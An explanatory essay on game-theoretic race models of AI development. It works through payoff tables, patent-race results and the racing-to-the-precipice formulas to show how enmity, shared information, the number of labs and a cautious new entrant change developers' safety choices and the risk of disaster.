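# Race models of AI risk: what extra competitors and a cautious new lab change

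## What a race model is, and why a cautious new lab is a puzzle for it

A race model of AI development uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the model, several developers each want to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. They can go faster by taking less care, but they all suffer if the winner's system goes badly wrong. Economists and AI researchers use such models to work out how much care developers take when they compete, and how that changes when more developers join, when one is far ahead, or when some mind a disaster more than others do.

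Three well-known AI companies began by promising to take special care. OpenAI started in 2015. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021, and Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each company drew people who were worried about AI into building it, and each became one more competitor. The practical question behind the mathematics is whether founding these companies brought more safety or just more competition.

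### What the founders said, and what their critics answer

The founders' distrust of existing developers is easier to find in private emails and press reports than in their public statements, which name no rival. OpenAI (2015) said only that, once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest. It also promised to spread AI as broadly "as is possible safely", according to the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) posted that day in *OpenAI Announced*, but the version on OpenAI's own site lacks the word "safely". Sam Altman, a co-founder, had been blunter in an email to Elon Musk that May, reprinted in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that humanity almost definitely could not stop itself from developing AI, so it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do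 it first". In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to an email that OpenAI later published. Hetzner (2024) reported that Sutskever, Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross had launched Safe Superintelligence, and Firstpost's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever launches new firm* (2024) attributed Sutskever's exit from OpenAI to a disagreement with its leadership over safety.

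The case for founding such a lab starts from Altman's premise that if somebody will build the system anyway, careful people should build it first. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds that safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable ones in existence, because the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic also acknowledges that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution could leave the most careful researchers with systems far behind the frontier. Safe Superintelligence plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", and relies on a business model that shields it from short-term commercial pressure.

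Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, objects to the premise. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that seizes control of the world and kills everyone. One is to build a machine that seizes control even earlier and spares people. The other is to stop anyone from building such machines, at least while it is unclear how dangerous they are. Grace thought the second was so basic that it deserved at least a hearing. In a 2023 article for TIME, she addressed the argument that a pause by a safer lab leaves the future to a more reckless one. She replied that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, which can make rushing the losing move. A commenter on the forum copy of Anthropic's statement, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, made the more concrete charge that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two ostensibly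 safety-minded organisations, were speeding up AI progress by racing each other.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the incumbents would have done if the newcomer had stayed out. If they would have worked at the same pace anyway, the newcomer could change only who wins. If its money, talent and publicity make everyone hurry, it also changes how carefully the others work and how soon the race ends. None of the founding statements includes an estimate of either effect. A race model cannot supply the true numbers, but anyone who uses one to make the argument has to state the numbers they are assuming.

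### The parts of a race model

Every race model has players, a choice between speed and safety, a rule for who wins, payoffs, and a disaster that harms everyone. The players are n labs, which some papers call teams or firms. The choice can be between careful and careless work, or it can be a matter of degree. In the racing-to-the-precipice model of 2013, each team picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, and a higher level slows the team down.

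A contest function then turns the labs' efforts into chances of winning. The contest is highly decisive if a small lead makes victory almost certain, and less so if luck plays a large part. The efforts depend on capability, which is a lab's strength before safety work reduces it. The capability gap is the difference in capability between the leader and a follower.

A lab's payoffs include the prize for winning and the value it places on losing to a rival whose system turns out safe. Enmity, written e, measures how much the lab minds losing in this way. At e = 0 the lab does not care who wins as long as the result is safe, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster.

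Modellers fill in these parts in very different ways. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a race over several rounds. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a theoretical model of two profit-seeking firms.

| Part | Fernández Domingos and Han | Fudenberg and Koh |
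|---|---|---|
| Players | Two participants | Two firms |
| Choice | Safe or Unsafe in each round | Any speed from 0 (pause) to 1 (race), at every moment |
| Who comes out ahead | Safe gains 1 step, Unsafe 1.5; at least five rounds, then a 20% chance of ending after each further one | No finish line; what counts is each firm's capability relative to the other's |
| Payoffs | Unsafe pays more at once | Profit rises with a firm's own capability and falls with its rival's |
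| Disaster | A private setback for a player who wins or ties, with a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90% | A shared disaster that ends both firms' profits for good |

The difference in the last row is large. An unsafe player in the experiment endangers only itself, so we can learn about the pressure to hurry from the experiment, but little about whether people hold back when the danger is shared.

### Equilibrium in a two-by-two game

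In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms voiced support. One obstacle, according to Fudenberg and Koh, is that a firm may see no point in holding back when it expects its competitors to keep going. A small game with invented numbers makes this reasoning precise.

Two labs, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one always wins. A careful winner's system is safe 90% of the time and a fast winner's 60% of the time. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner. Every other outcome is worth 0, including a safe win by the rival, so enmity is 1. When both labs are careful, each expects 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45. When both are fast, each expects 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30. When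 only one is fast, it expects 0.6 × 100 = 60 and the careful lab expects 0.

| A's payoff, B's payoff | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 45, 45 | 0, 60 |
| A fast | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

A does better by going fast whether B is careful or fast. It expects 60 instead of 45 if B is careful, and 30 instead of 0 if B is fast. B faces the same payoffs, so both go fast. This pair of choices is called a Nash equilibrium, or just an equilibrium, because neither lab gains by changing its own choice alone. Both would prefer the top left cell, where both are careful, each expects 45, and the chance of disaster is 10% instead of 40%, but neither can get there by itself. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

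Small changes to the payoffs undo this result. If a rival's safe win is worth 50 instead of 0, enmity falls to one half. Two careful labs then expect 67.5 each, and a lab that switches to fast alone still gets 60, so neither has a reason to switch. Two fast labs expect 45 each, and one that switched to careful alone would get 30. The game now has two equilibria, one where both labs are careful and one where both are fast, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

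Greater danger can keep labs careful, just as lower enmity can. If a fast winner's system in the first table were safe only 40% of the time, the only fast lab would expect 40, less than the 45 it would get if both labs were careful. Even a lab that cares only about winning would then stay careful if it trusted its rival to do the same.

Much of the informal dispute is about this point. The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objects to the common claim that OpenAI and Anthropic, or the United States and China, would each rather build regardless of what the other does. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. Whether they are right depends on how much safety a slower pace adds and how much a lab loses when a rival succeeds safely, and nobody has measured either well.

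The experiment offers a little evidence on how people behave under such pressure. Fernández Domingos and Han found that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In a single round of the first game above, the rival's choice should make no difference, since fast is better either way. Repeated play makes the comparison less clear, because over many rounds people can match a rival's earlier choices even in a prisoner's dilemma. The finding also comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers ran after their preregistered predictions about the level of risk and people's risk preferences had failed.

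### Patent races: do more rivals mean more effort?

Much of the mathematics for larger races comes from the economics of patents, where only the first firm to reach an invention collects the prize. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) modeled n identical firms that each pay a sum x at the start and finish at a random date. Paying more raises a firm's success rate h(x), which is its chance per unit of time of finishing if it hasn't already, but the returns eventually diminish.

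Rates of this kind add up, so with n firms the invention arrives at a total rate of n·h(x), and the average wait is 1/(n·h(x)). Each firm's chance of coming first is a contest function, equal to its own rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates.

An extra rival lowers every firm's chance of getting its money back, so each firm invests less in Loury's equilibrium. The invention still arrives sooner, provided the equilibrium is stable, because the additional firm contributes more than the others cut. For example, suppose the success rate is the square root of spending, the interest rate is zero, and the prize is 100. With two firms, each spends 12.5. With five, each spends 8, which is 36% less, and the average wait is half as long.

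Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption and reversed the first of these results. Their firms pay a fixed sum at the start and then a running cost x, which stops as soon as anybody wins. Leaving the fixed sum aside, a firm's expected profit is

(V·h(x) − x) / (a + h(x) + r),

where V is the prize, a is the combined success rate of its rivals and r is the interest rate. Faster rivals shrink the expected prize and the expected bill in the same proportion, so they no longer make spending a worse bargain. They also remove a reason to dawdle. A firm that speeds up brings its own profitable race to an earlier end, and this matters less when rivals are about to end it anyway. Each firm therefore spends more as rivals join. In the square-root case, with interest again ignored, going from two firms to five raises each firm's rate of spending by 78% and cuts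 the average wait to 30% of what it was.

So whether an extra lab makes the others try harder depends partly on how labs pay for their work. A data centre that a lab must finance in advance is like the cost in Loury's model, while salaries and electricity are like the costs in Lee and Wilde's. AI companies have large costs of both kinds, and we can't tell from the patent models alone which effect is larger. In both models, though, the race ends sooner when there are more firms.

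Loury also found that each firm invests more than would be best for all the firms together, because it ignores how its investment reduces its rivals' chances of winning. That conclusion still holds under Lee and Wilde's different assumption about costs.

### A danger that losers and bystanders share

In a patent race, the worst that can happen to a firm is losing its investment. Consumers get the invention whoever wins, and getting it sooner is, if anything, good for them. AI race models add a possible disaster that would harm the winner, the losers and people who never entered the race, so an earlier finish can make people worse off.

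Fudenberg and Koh trace their model to Loury and to Lee and Wilde, and say this shared danger is what separates it from the older work. The disaster, like the invention, arrives at a random date, and its rate of arrival is called the hazard. With a steady hazard of 2% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is about 82%. In their model, the hazard is zero when the leading firm's capability is at or below a safety threshold, which rises steadily over time, and positive when it is above the threshold.

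Now a lab that speeds up harms others in two ways. It lowers their chance of winning, as in Loury's race, and it exposes them to a danger it need not count in full, which is the hazard externality. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that count only the profits they would lose in a disaster, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of society's losses into account.

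That remark concerns the two firms already in the race, whereas a cautious entrant would be a third. By a cautious entrant, I mean a newcomer that values safety more than the incumbents do or has committed itself to more of it. Its entry makes the average lab more careful but also adds a competitor. The patent results cover only the effect of adding a competitor, because they assume identical firms, and that effect brings the finish forward whatever the newcomer's intentions. Its caution can lower the risk only if it sometimes wins in place of a riskier lab, or if it changes what the other labs do.

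## The racing-to-the-precipice model, step by step

Firms in the patent models choose only how much to spend. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead let developers choose how much danger to accept in order to finish first. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the short report in October 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* printed a version in 2016. Later modellers have relaxed several of the model's assumptions, so we can see which results still hold.

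### Teams, scores and payoffs

Each of n teams draws a random capability c between 0 and µ. All values in that range are equally likely, and the teams' draws are independent. Each team then chooses a safety level s, and its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.

Full safety therefore lowers every team's score by exactly 1 point, and a larger µ makes that reduction smaller relative to differences in skill. At µ = 10, two teams often differ by several points, so a team usually gains little by abandoning all its precautions. At µ = 0.1, a team can make up any gap in skill by giving up a tenth of full safety.

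The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. So a team expects s if it wins with safety s, and (1 − e)s if a rival wins with the same safety. The difference, es, is what a team gains by taking the win from an equally careful rival, and it is the team's only reason to reduce safety.

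Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts, until no team gains by cutting further. They leave out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

### How much safety each team chooses

The answer depends on what teams know about capability. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. This is fairly plausible because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, AI developers know what resources they have, but not how hard the problem is or which approach will solve it.

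All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε, which raises its score by ε. The cut changes the result only if the strongest rival was ahead by less than ε, and the probability of that is ε/µ, however many teams there are. Turning such a loss into a win is worth es, so the expected gain is ε·es/µ. The cost falls on the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, because its AI is now less likely to work. That cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

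es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If µ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams choose full safety. A team benefits from reducing its safety level whenever that level is above µ/(en), and from raising it whenever it is below.

Each team now knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's. Its safety can depend on x, so we write it as a rule, s(x), instead of a single number. We assume that a stronger team still has the higher score after the deduction for safety, so the strongest team always wins. A team with capability x then wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1).

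A cut of ε now gets a team past more rivals than before, because scores are closer together than capabilities. Stronger teams spend some of their advantage on safety, so one extra point of capability adds only 1 − s′(x) to the score, where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. An extra ε of score is therefore as good as an extra ε/(1 − s′(x)) of capability. The chance that the strongest rival lies within that distance is

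ε/(1 − s′(x)) × (n − 1)x^(n−2)/µ^(n−1).

Multiplying by es(x) gives the expected gain from the cut. The expected cost is ε times the chance of winning anyway, (x/µ)^(n−1). Setting the two equal and cancelling the common factors leaves

es(x)(n − 1) = x(1 − s′(x)).

To solve this, try a rule in which safety is proportional to capability, s(x) = kx. The equation becomes ek(n − 1) = 1 − k, so k = 1/(en − e + 1) and

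s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1. Weak teams take the most risk. They rarely win, so the danger in their own AI seldom matters to them.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the calculation is about two teams, the leader and the one in second place. Call the gap between them ∆, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level just under s − ∆, and it then expects about s − ∆. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. So it undercuts when

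s − ∆ > (1 − e)s, which means s > ∆/e.

The leader loses the race if its safety exceeds ∆/e, and it has no reason to go lower, so it chooses s = ∆/e, or full safety if the gap ∆ is at least e.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) builds a more general model that contains this one as a limiting case. In that limit, the second team, which loses the race, chooses a safety level (1 − e) times the leader's. This is just low enough to bring it level with the leader whenever the gap is smaller than e, so the leader would fall behind if it added any safety. At e = 1 the second team takes no precautions.

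The overall probability of disaster is the average of 1 − s over all possible random draws of the teams' capabilities. With no information, every team chooses the same s, so the probability is just 1 − s. When teams know only their own capability, the average is taken over the winner's capability, which is the highest of n draws. With public information, it is taken over the gap between the top two teams, which exceeds ∆ with probability ((µ − ∆)/µ)^n.

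| Teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n) |
| Everyone's | ∆/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) |

### A race worked by hand

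With two teams (n = 2), full enmity (e = 1) and a µ of 2, the no-information case gives s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1. Both teams are fully safe, and the probability of disaster is 0%.

If each team knows its own capability, then en − e + 1 = 2 and s(x) = x/2. The higher of two random draws between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3, and the probability of disaster is 33%.

With public information, the winner's safety equals the gap. The winner is fully safe if the gap is 1 or more, which has a (1/2)² = 25% chance. A smaller gap ∆ leaves a risk of 1 − ∆ and has density 1 − ∆/2, so the total risk is the integral of (1 − ∆)(1 − ∆/2) from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 3/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, or about 42%.

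A single draw makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose the two capabilities turn out to be 1.6 and 1.2.

| Teams know | Safety of stronger team | Safety of weaker team | Scores | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0% |
| Only their own | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 20% |
| Everyone's | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 and 1.2 | 60% |

The same team wins every time, though in the last row it needs to reduce its safety slightly to break the tie. The risk comes entirely from the safety the winner gives up to stay ahead, and that sacrifice never leads to a different winner.

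### What µ and e do to the risk

More weight on skill makes the race safer, and so does less enmity. The next table applies the formulas to two teams.

| µ | e | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

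As µ approaches 0, skill hardly matters and every team drops all its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about µ, because the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion is to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks adds little speed. They are more hopeful about lowering enmity through trust between groups, shared discoveries, joint projects and common aims. Adding teams also generally increases risk, with an exception when teams know only their own capability.

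When teams know everything or nothing, the risk depends only on the ratio µ/e. Halving enmity therefore lowers the risk as much as doubling µ, which is why some percentages in the table repeat.

Emery-Xu and colleagues note that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals or because the technology would leave the loser badly exposed. A state has little reason to cut corners on a next-generation fighter jet, even against a bitter enemy, because losing that race would do it little harm. Developers can change the size of the prize by agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that if the winner must give part of its profits to good causes, the model behaves as if enmity were lower, provided the losers value those causes.

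The value of e also depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose a team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 0, and a disaster at −9. Rescaling these values so that a disaster is 0 and the team's own win is 1 puts the rival's win at 0.9, so e is only 0.1. In the two-team race with µ = 2 and public information, the risk then falls from 42% to about 5%. A developer that believes the race could end in human extinction should therefore have a low e, however much it dislikes its rivals.

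Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, overlook this when they add a separate variable for the harm from losing control. They argue that without it an uncontrolled AI could never count as worse than subordination to a rival, but any e below 1 already makes it worse. Their more important change is that each of two states can only pause, with full safety, or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Sometimes mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in the small game with lower enmity in the previous section. In other cases the front-runner pauses while the laggard races.

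Low enmity does not guarantee full safety when teams know only their own capability. As e approaches 0, the rule s(x) = x/(en − e + 1) approaches s(x) = x. With two teams and µ = 1, the probability of disaster is still one third, even though the teams hardly care who wins. A team with capability 0.3, for example, chooses a safety level close to 0.3. If it is the strongest team and adds a little more safety, it loses to a weaker team that is even less careful, so its restraint makes disaster more likely.

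This trap depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, so a team that slows down slightly becomes only slightly less likely to win. In their model, safety does become complete as enmity vanishes. They also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The precipice model, in which even the smallest lead guarantees a win, therefore probably overstates the pressure to skimp on safety in a field where breakthroughs are hard to predict.

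### Does safety always cost speed?

In the score c − s, every bit of safety slows a team down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the slowdown from safety testing the alignment tax. A more recent model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, keeps this trade-off by having firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety.

The trade-off may not hold for all safety work. A commenter in the forum thread *AI arms race* suggested that developers would need some kinds of safety just to make their systems effective in the real world. Even a team that cared only about winning would choose that much safety, so the risk would be lower than the formulas imply.

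Safety work might also slow teams less than the model assumes. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by half a point instead of a whole point, the effect is the same as doubling µ. For two teams with full enmity, public information and µ = 1, the risk falls from 67% to 42%.

But a discovery that gives every team some safety without slowing it down may not help at all. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.3. A discovery then gives each team an extra 0.2 of safety. The condition for undercutting hasn't changed, so both teams give up 0.2 of their other safety to go faster, and the leader's total safety is still 0.6.

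With enmity at 1, by contrast, the leader keeps all the extra safety from the discovery. The leader starts at 0.3 and the follower at 0, where it has no precautions left to trade for speed. After the discovery, the leader is at 0.5 and the follower at 0.2.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes the same pattern in a related model. Competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but safer methods do reduce the danger when companies are already near their maximum performance, because they have little to gain by taking more risk. Relaxing the assumption that safety slows development therefore tends to lower the risk, but sometimes leaves it unchanged.

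### Can only the winner cause a disaster?

The precipice model ends when the first AI arrives. It covers a reckless team that wins by building a disastrous system first, but not a losing team that causes a disaster with a test during the race or builds its own dangerous system later.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add this possibility by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. In the earlier two-team race with no information, µ = 2 and e = 1, the original model gives no risk. If the two teams' safety levels count equally, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the probability of disaster rises to 50%. A team's own safety still slows it down as much as before, but does only half as much to make its own victory safe. The rest of the benefit goes to its rival's victory, which is worth nothing to the team at full enmity.

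When capabilities differ, the loser is usually the weaker team, and weaker teams take less care. At full enmity and with public information, the follower in the original model takes no precautions, which is harmless only because nobody switches on its AI. If the model also lets the loser's AI cause harm, the risk rises in all three information cases.

How much the risk rises depends on whether the loser uses its system. In the model of states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so giving it the option to cause a disaster raises the risk less than the weighted average suggests.

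### Do all teams mind losing equally?

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that every team has the same enmity towards every other, and mention varying it as a possible refinement. With public information, the second team's willingness to undercut the leader on safety limits how safe the leader can be, so varying the enmity can raise or lower the risk, depending on which team is more hostile.

Teams may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that democracies fear one more than autocracies do. They find that a democracy takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it gives up some of its own safety in response to its rival's corner-cutting. Averaging the two sides' attitudes would miss that response, although the paper does find that expected safety rises, or at least does not fall, when the players on average consider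 a disaster worse.

### Is the race a single decision?

Each team in the precipice model chooses its safety level once, so it cannot match a rival that slows down or punish one that speeds up. The story of teams gradually cutting safety describes how they might reach the equilibrium, but the mathematics includes only the equilibrium itself. Fudenberg and Koh classify the model as a static game for this reason.

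When firms can observe and respond to each other, restraint is possible but not guaranteed. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low. Both racing and pacing are equilibria at intermediate levels of danger, and of the two, only pacing is an equilibrium when the danger is high enough. In the precipice model, by contrast, teams with high enmity may accept almost certain disaster.

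Adding time does not always add this kind of restraint. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a race takes many rounds and teams that skip safety procedures move faster. But in the basic version of the model, the risk falls on the team that skips them, as it did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

Firms that choose when to deploy can also learn from one another's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of going first can make firms deploy too early, but that a firm may instead wait and let its rivals experiment. The precipice model includes the incentive to rush but not the incentive to wait, because a team has no decisions left to make once a rival finishes.

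## How the number of competitors changes the risk

A patent race ends sooner when more firms compete. In most models of AI races, extra competitors also make the outcome more dangerous, but in some, a third or fourth competitor lowers the risk. The result depends on what an extra lab brings to the race and how the dangers from individual labs combine.

### Adding teams in the precipice model

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas hold for any number of teams, so we can add teams one at a time while keeping everything else the same. The probabilities of disaster below assume full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2.

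| Number of teams | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 20% as the field grows from two teams to five. Each team then has less reason to be careful, and its safety drops from 1 to 0.4.

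If all teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on the gap between the top two. That gap tends to shrink as more teams draw their capabilities from the same range. Its average is µ/(n + 1), so with µ = 2 it falls from 0.67 for two teams to 0.33 for five. A newcomer that ranks third or lower doesn't affect the risk, and one that is far ahead of the rest can make that race safer.

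When teams know only their own capability, a race at full enmity is riskier with five teams than with two. A team with capability x chooses safety x/n, where n is the number of teams, so a team of any given capability chooses 60% less safety in a field of five than in a field of two. The most capable team wins, and the winner's average capability rises from 1.33 with two teams to 1.67 with five. Greater capability leads the winner to choose more safety, but not enough to offset the 60% reduction.

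Extra teams can lower the risk in this case if skill matters more and losing bothers teams less. The next table uses µ = 5 and e = 0.5.

| Number of teams | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 0% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 4 | 0% | 1.25% | 18% |
| 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |
| 9 | 0% | 10% | 35% |

In the middle column, a team takes risks only if its capability is below en − e + 1, the point at which its safety rule reaches 1. With two teams, that point is 1.5. The winner falls below it only if both teams do, which happens in 0.3² = 9% of races. The average risk in those races is one third, so the overall risk is 3%. With five teams, the point rises to 3, but all five must fall below it, which happens in 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of races. The average risk in those races is one sixth, so the overall risk is 1.3%.

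The benefit has a limit. With nine teams, the point reaches 5, the highest capability any team can have, so almost every winner takes some risk.

By Armstrong and his co-authors' own formula, a third team lowers the risk if enmity is below 1/7, however small µ is. This is an exception to their statement that extra teams certainly make matters worse when µ is low. At e = 0.1 and µ = 1, for example, the risk is 39.4% with two teams, 37.5% with three, 38.5% with four and 40.5% with five. We found earlier that a developer that regards a disaster as far worse than a rival's success has an enmity of 0.1, so among such developers the number of teams hardly changes the risk.

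Armstrong and colleagues would reduce the number of teams by encouraging groups to merge. They think splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and that the new teams would then somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

A merger in the model only removes a team, because the merged team draws its capability from the same range as any other. A real merger may also make a team stronger, so it can raise or lower the risk depending on which teams merge. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0, with full enmity and public information. The leader's safety equals its lead over the second team, which is 0.4, so the risk is 60%. If the two strongest teams merge and stay at 1.6, the lead grows to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If the two weaker teams merge and together reach 1.5, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

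### More firms sharing the same resources

In the precipice model, a new team brings its own capability and takes nothing from the others. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn instead have more firms share the same total resources. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Resources put into safety lower the risk of doom but delay AGI.

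Splitting the industry into more firms moves part of the fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. This raises both total speed and the chance that AGI brings disaster once it arrives. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, explains that each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pool stays at 100, and that each firm puts 60% into speed when there are two firms and 80% when there are five. The industry's spending on safety then halves, from 40 to 20.

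The paper also finds that each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Firms keep racing above that level, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value. Dziuda argues that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well join and hope to win.

A made-up case shows how a firm can gain by racing even when the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Suppose five firms are racing, the risk of disaster is 60%, a safe win is worth 120 to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm 100. The expected value of achieving AGI is 0.4 × 120 − 0.6 × 100 = −12, so even a firm sure to win the race would prefer that nobody built it. But if one firm stays out and the other four carry on at the same risk, it still expects to lose 60. Joining gives it a one-in-five chance of winning, which adds 0.2 × 0.4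 × 120 = 9.6 and reduces its expected loss to 50.4. With these payoffs, the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative when the risk passes 54.5%. If every extra firm raises the risk, the critical market size is the number of firms that pushes it past that point.

The precipice model can't produce this result, because some team always builds the AI and the model assigns no payoff to the case where nobody does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* comes closer. In that model, every player's payoff includes the loss from a catastrophe, so the loss cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, and a worse catastrophe doesn't slow the race.

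The critical size also matters for policies that limit computing power. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner on average, but they lower the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical size and raise it when the number is above. UChicago Harris explains that when there are few firms, extra resources may improve safety because developers can then fund safety work alongside their capability work. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The paper also finds that consolidation, like cautious public entry, can improve welfare in some circumstances.

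*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) concludes that when the competitors are alike, more expensive computing power promotes safety if and only if the production of performance scales faster than the production of safety. According to this model, a government that wants to ration chips would need to know how the technology scales, whereas according to the other model it would need to know the number of firms.

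### Labs that bring their own compute

In Gan's (2026) model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab has its own compute (chips, data centres and electricity), so adding a lab takes none away from the others. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all the labs have at stake.

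Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before AI becomes very capable, but it also prolongs the time that dangerous systems are in use. Gan calls the net effect of one more month of delay the value of a month, V, defined as the reduction in total hazard over the takeoff period. If V is 1%, an extra month lowers that total by 0.01.

With n labs racing, a lab accepts another month of delay only if V is at least

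nr + κ(n − 1)π.

Gan calls this the racing hurdle. The monthly discount rate, r, is the fraction of a payoff's value that a lab loses by receiving it a month later. κ measures how much a lead improves a lab's odds of winning. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a lab one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level. π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. If the prize is worth Π and each of the n labs also has a business worth B whether it wins or loses, then π = Π/(Π + nB).

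To see where the formula comes from, take one lab in a field of n equally fast ones. A month of delay costs it r in discounting. It also reduces the lab's 1/n chance of winning by the fraction κ(n − 1)/n, and because the prize makes up a share π of what the lab expects to receive, it gives up κ(n − 1)π/n of its payoff. In return, the total hazard falls by only V/n, because just one of the n labs has slowed down. The lab is willing to wait if

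V/n ≥ r + κ(n − 1)π/n,

and multiplying by n gives the hurdle.

The nr term includes the hazard externality. If a common rule slowed all the labs together, the hurdle would be just r. A lab that slows down alone faces an extra (n − 1)r because it bears the full loss from its own delay but produces only 1/n of the safety benefit. With three labs in Gan's example, discounting adds 0.25% a month to the hurdle, the hazard externality 0.5%, and the contest 7.5%.

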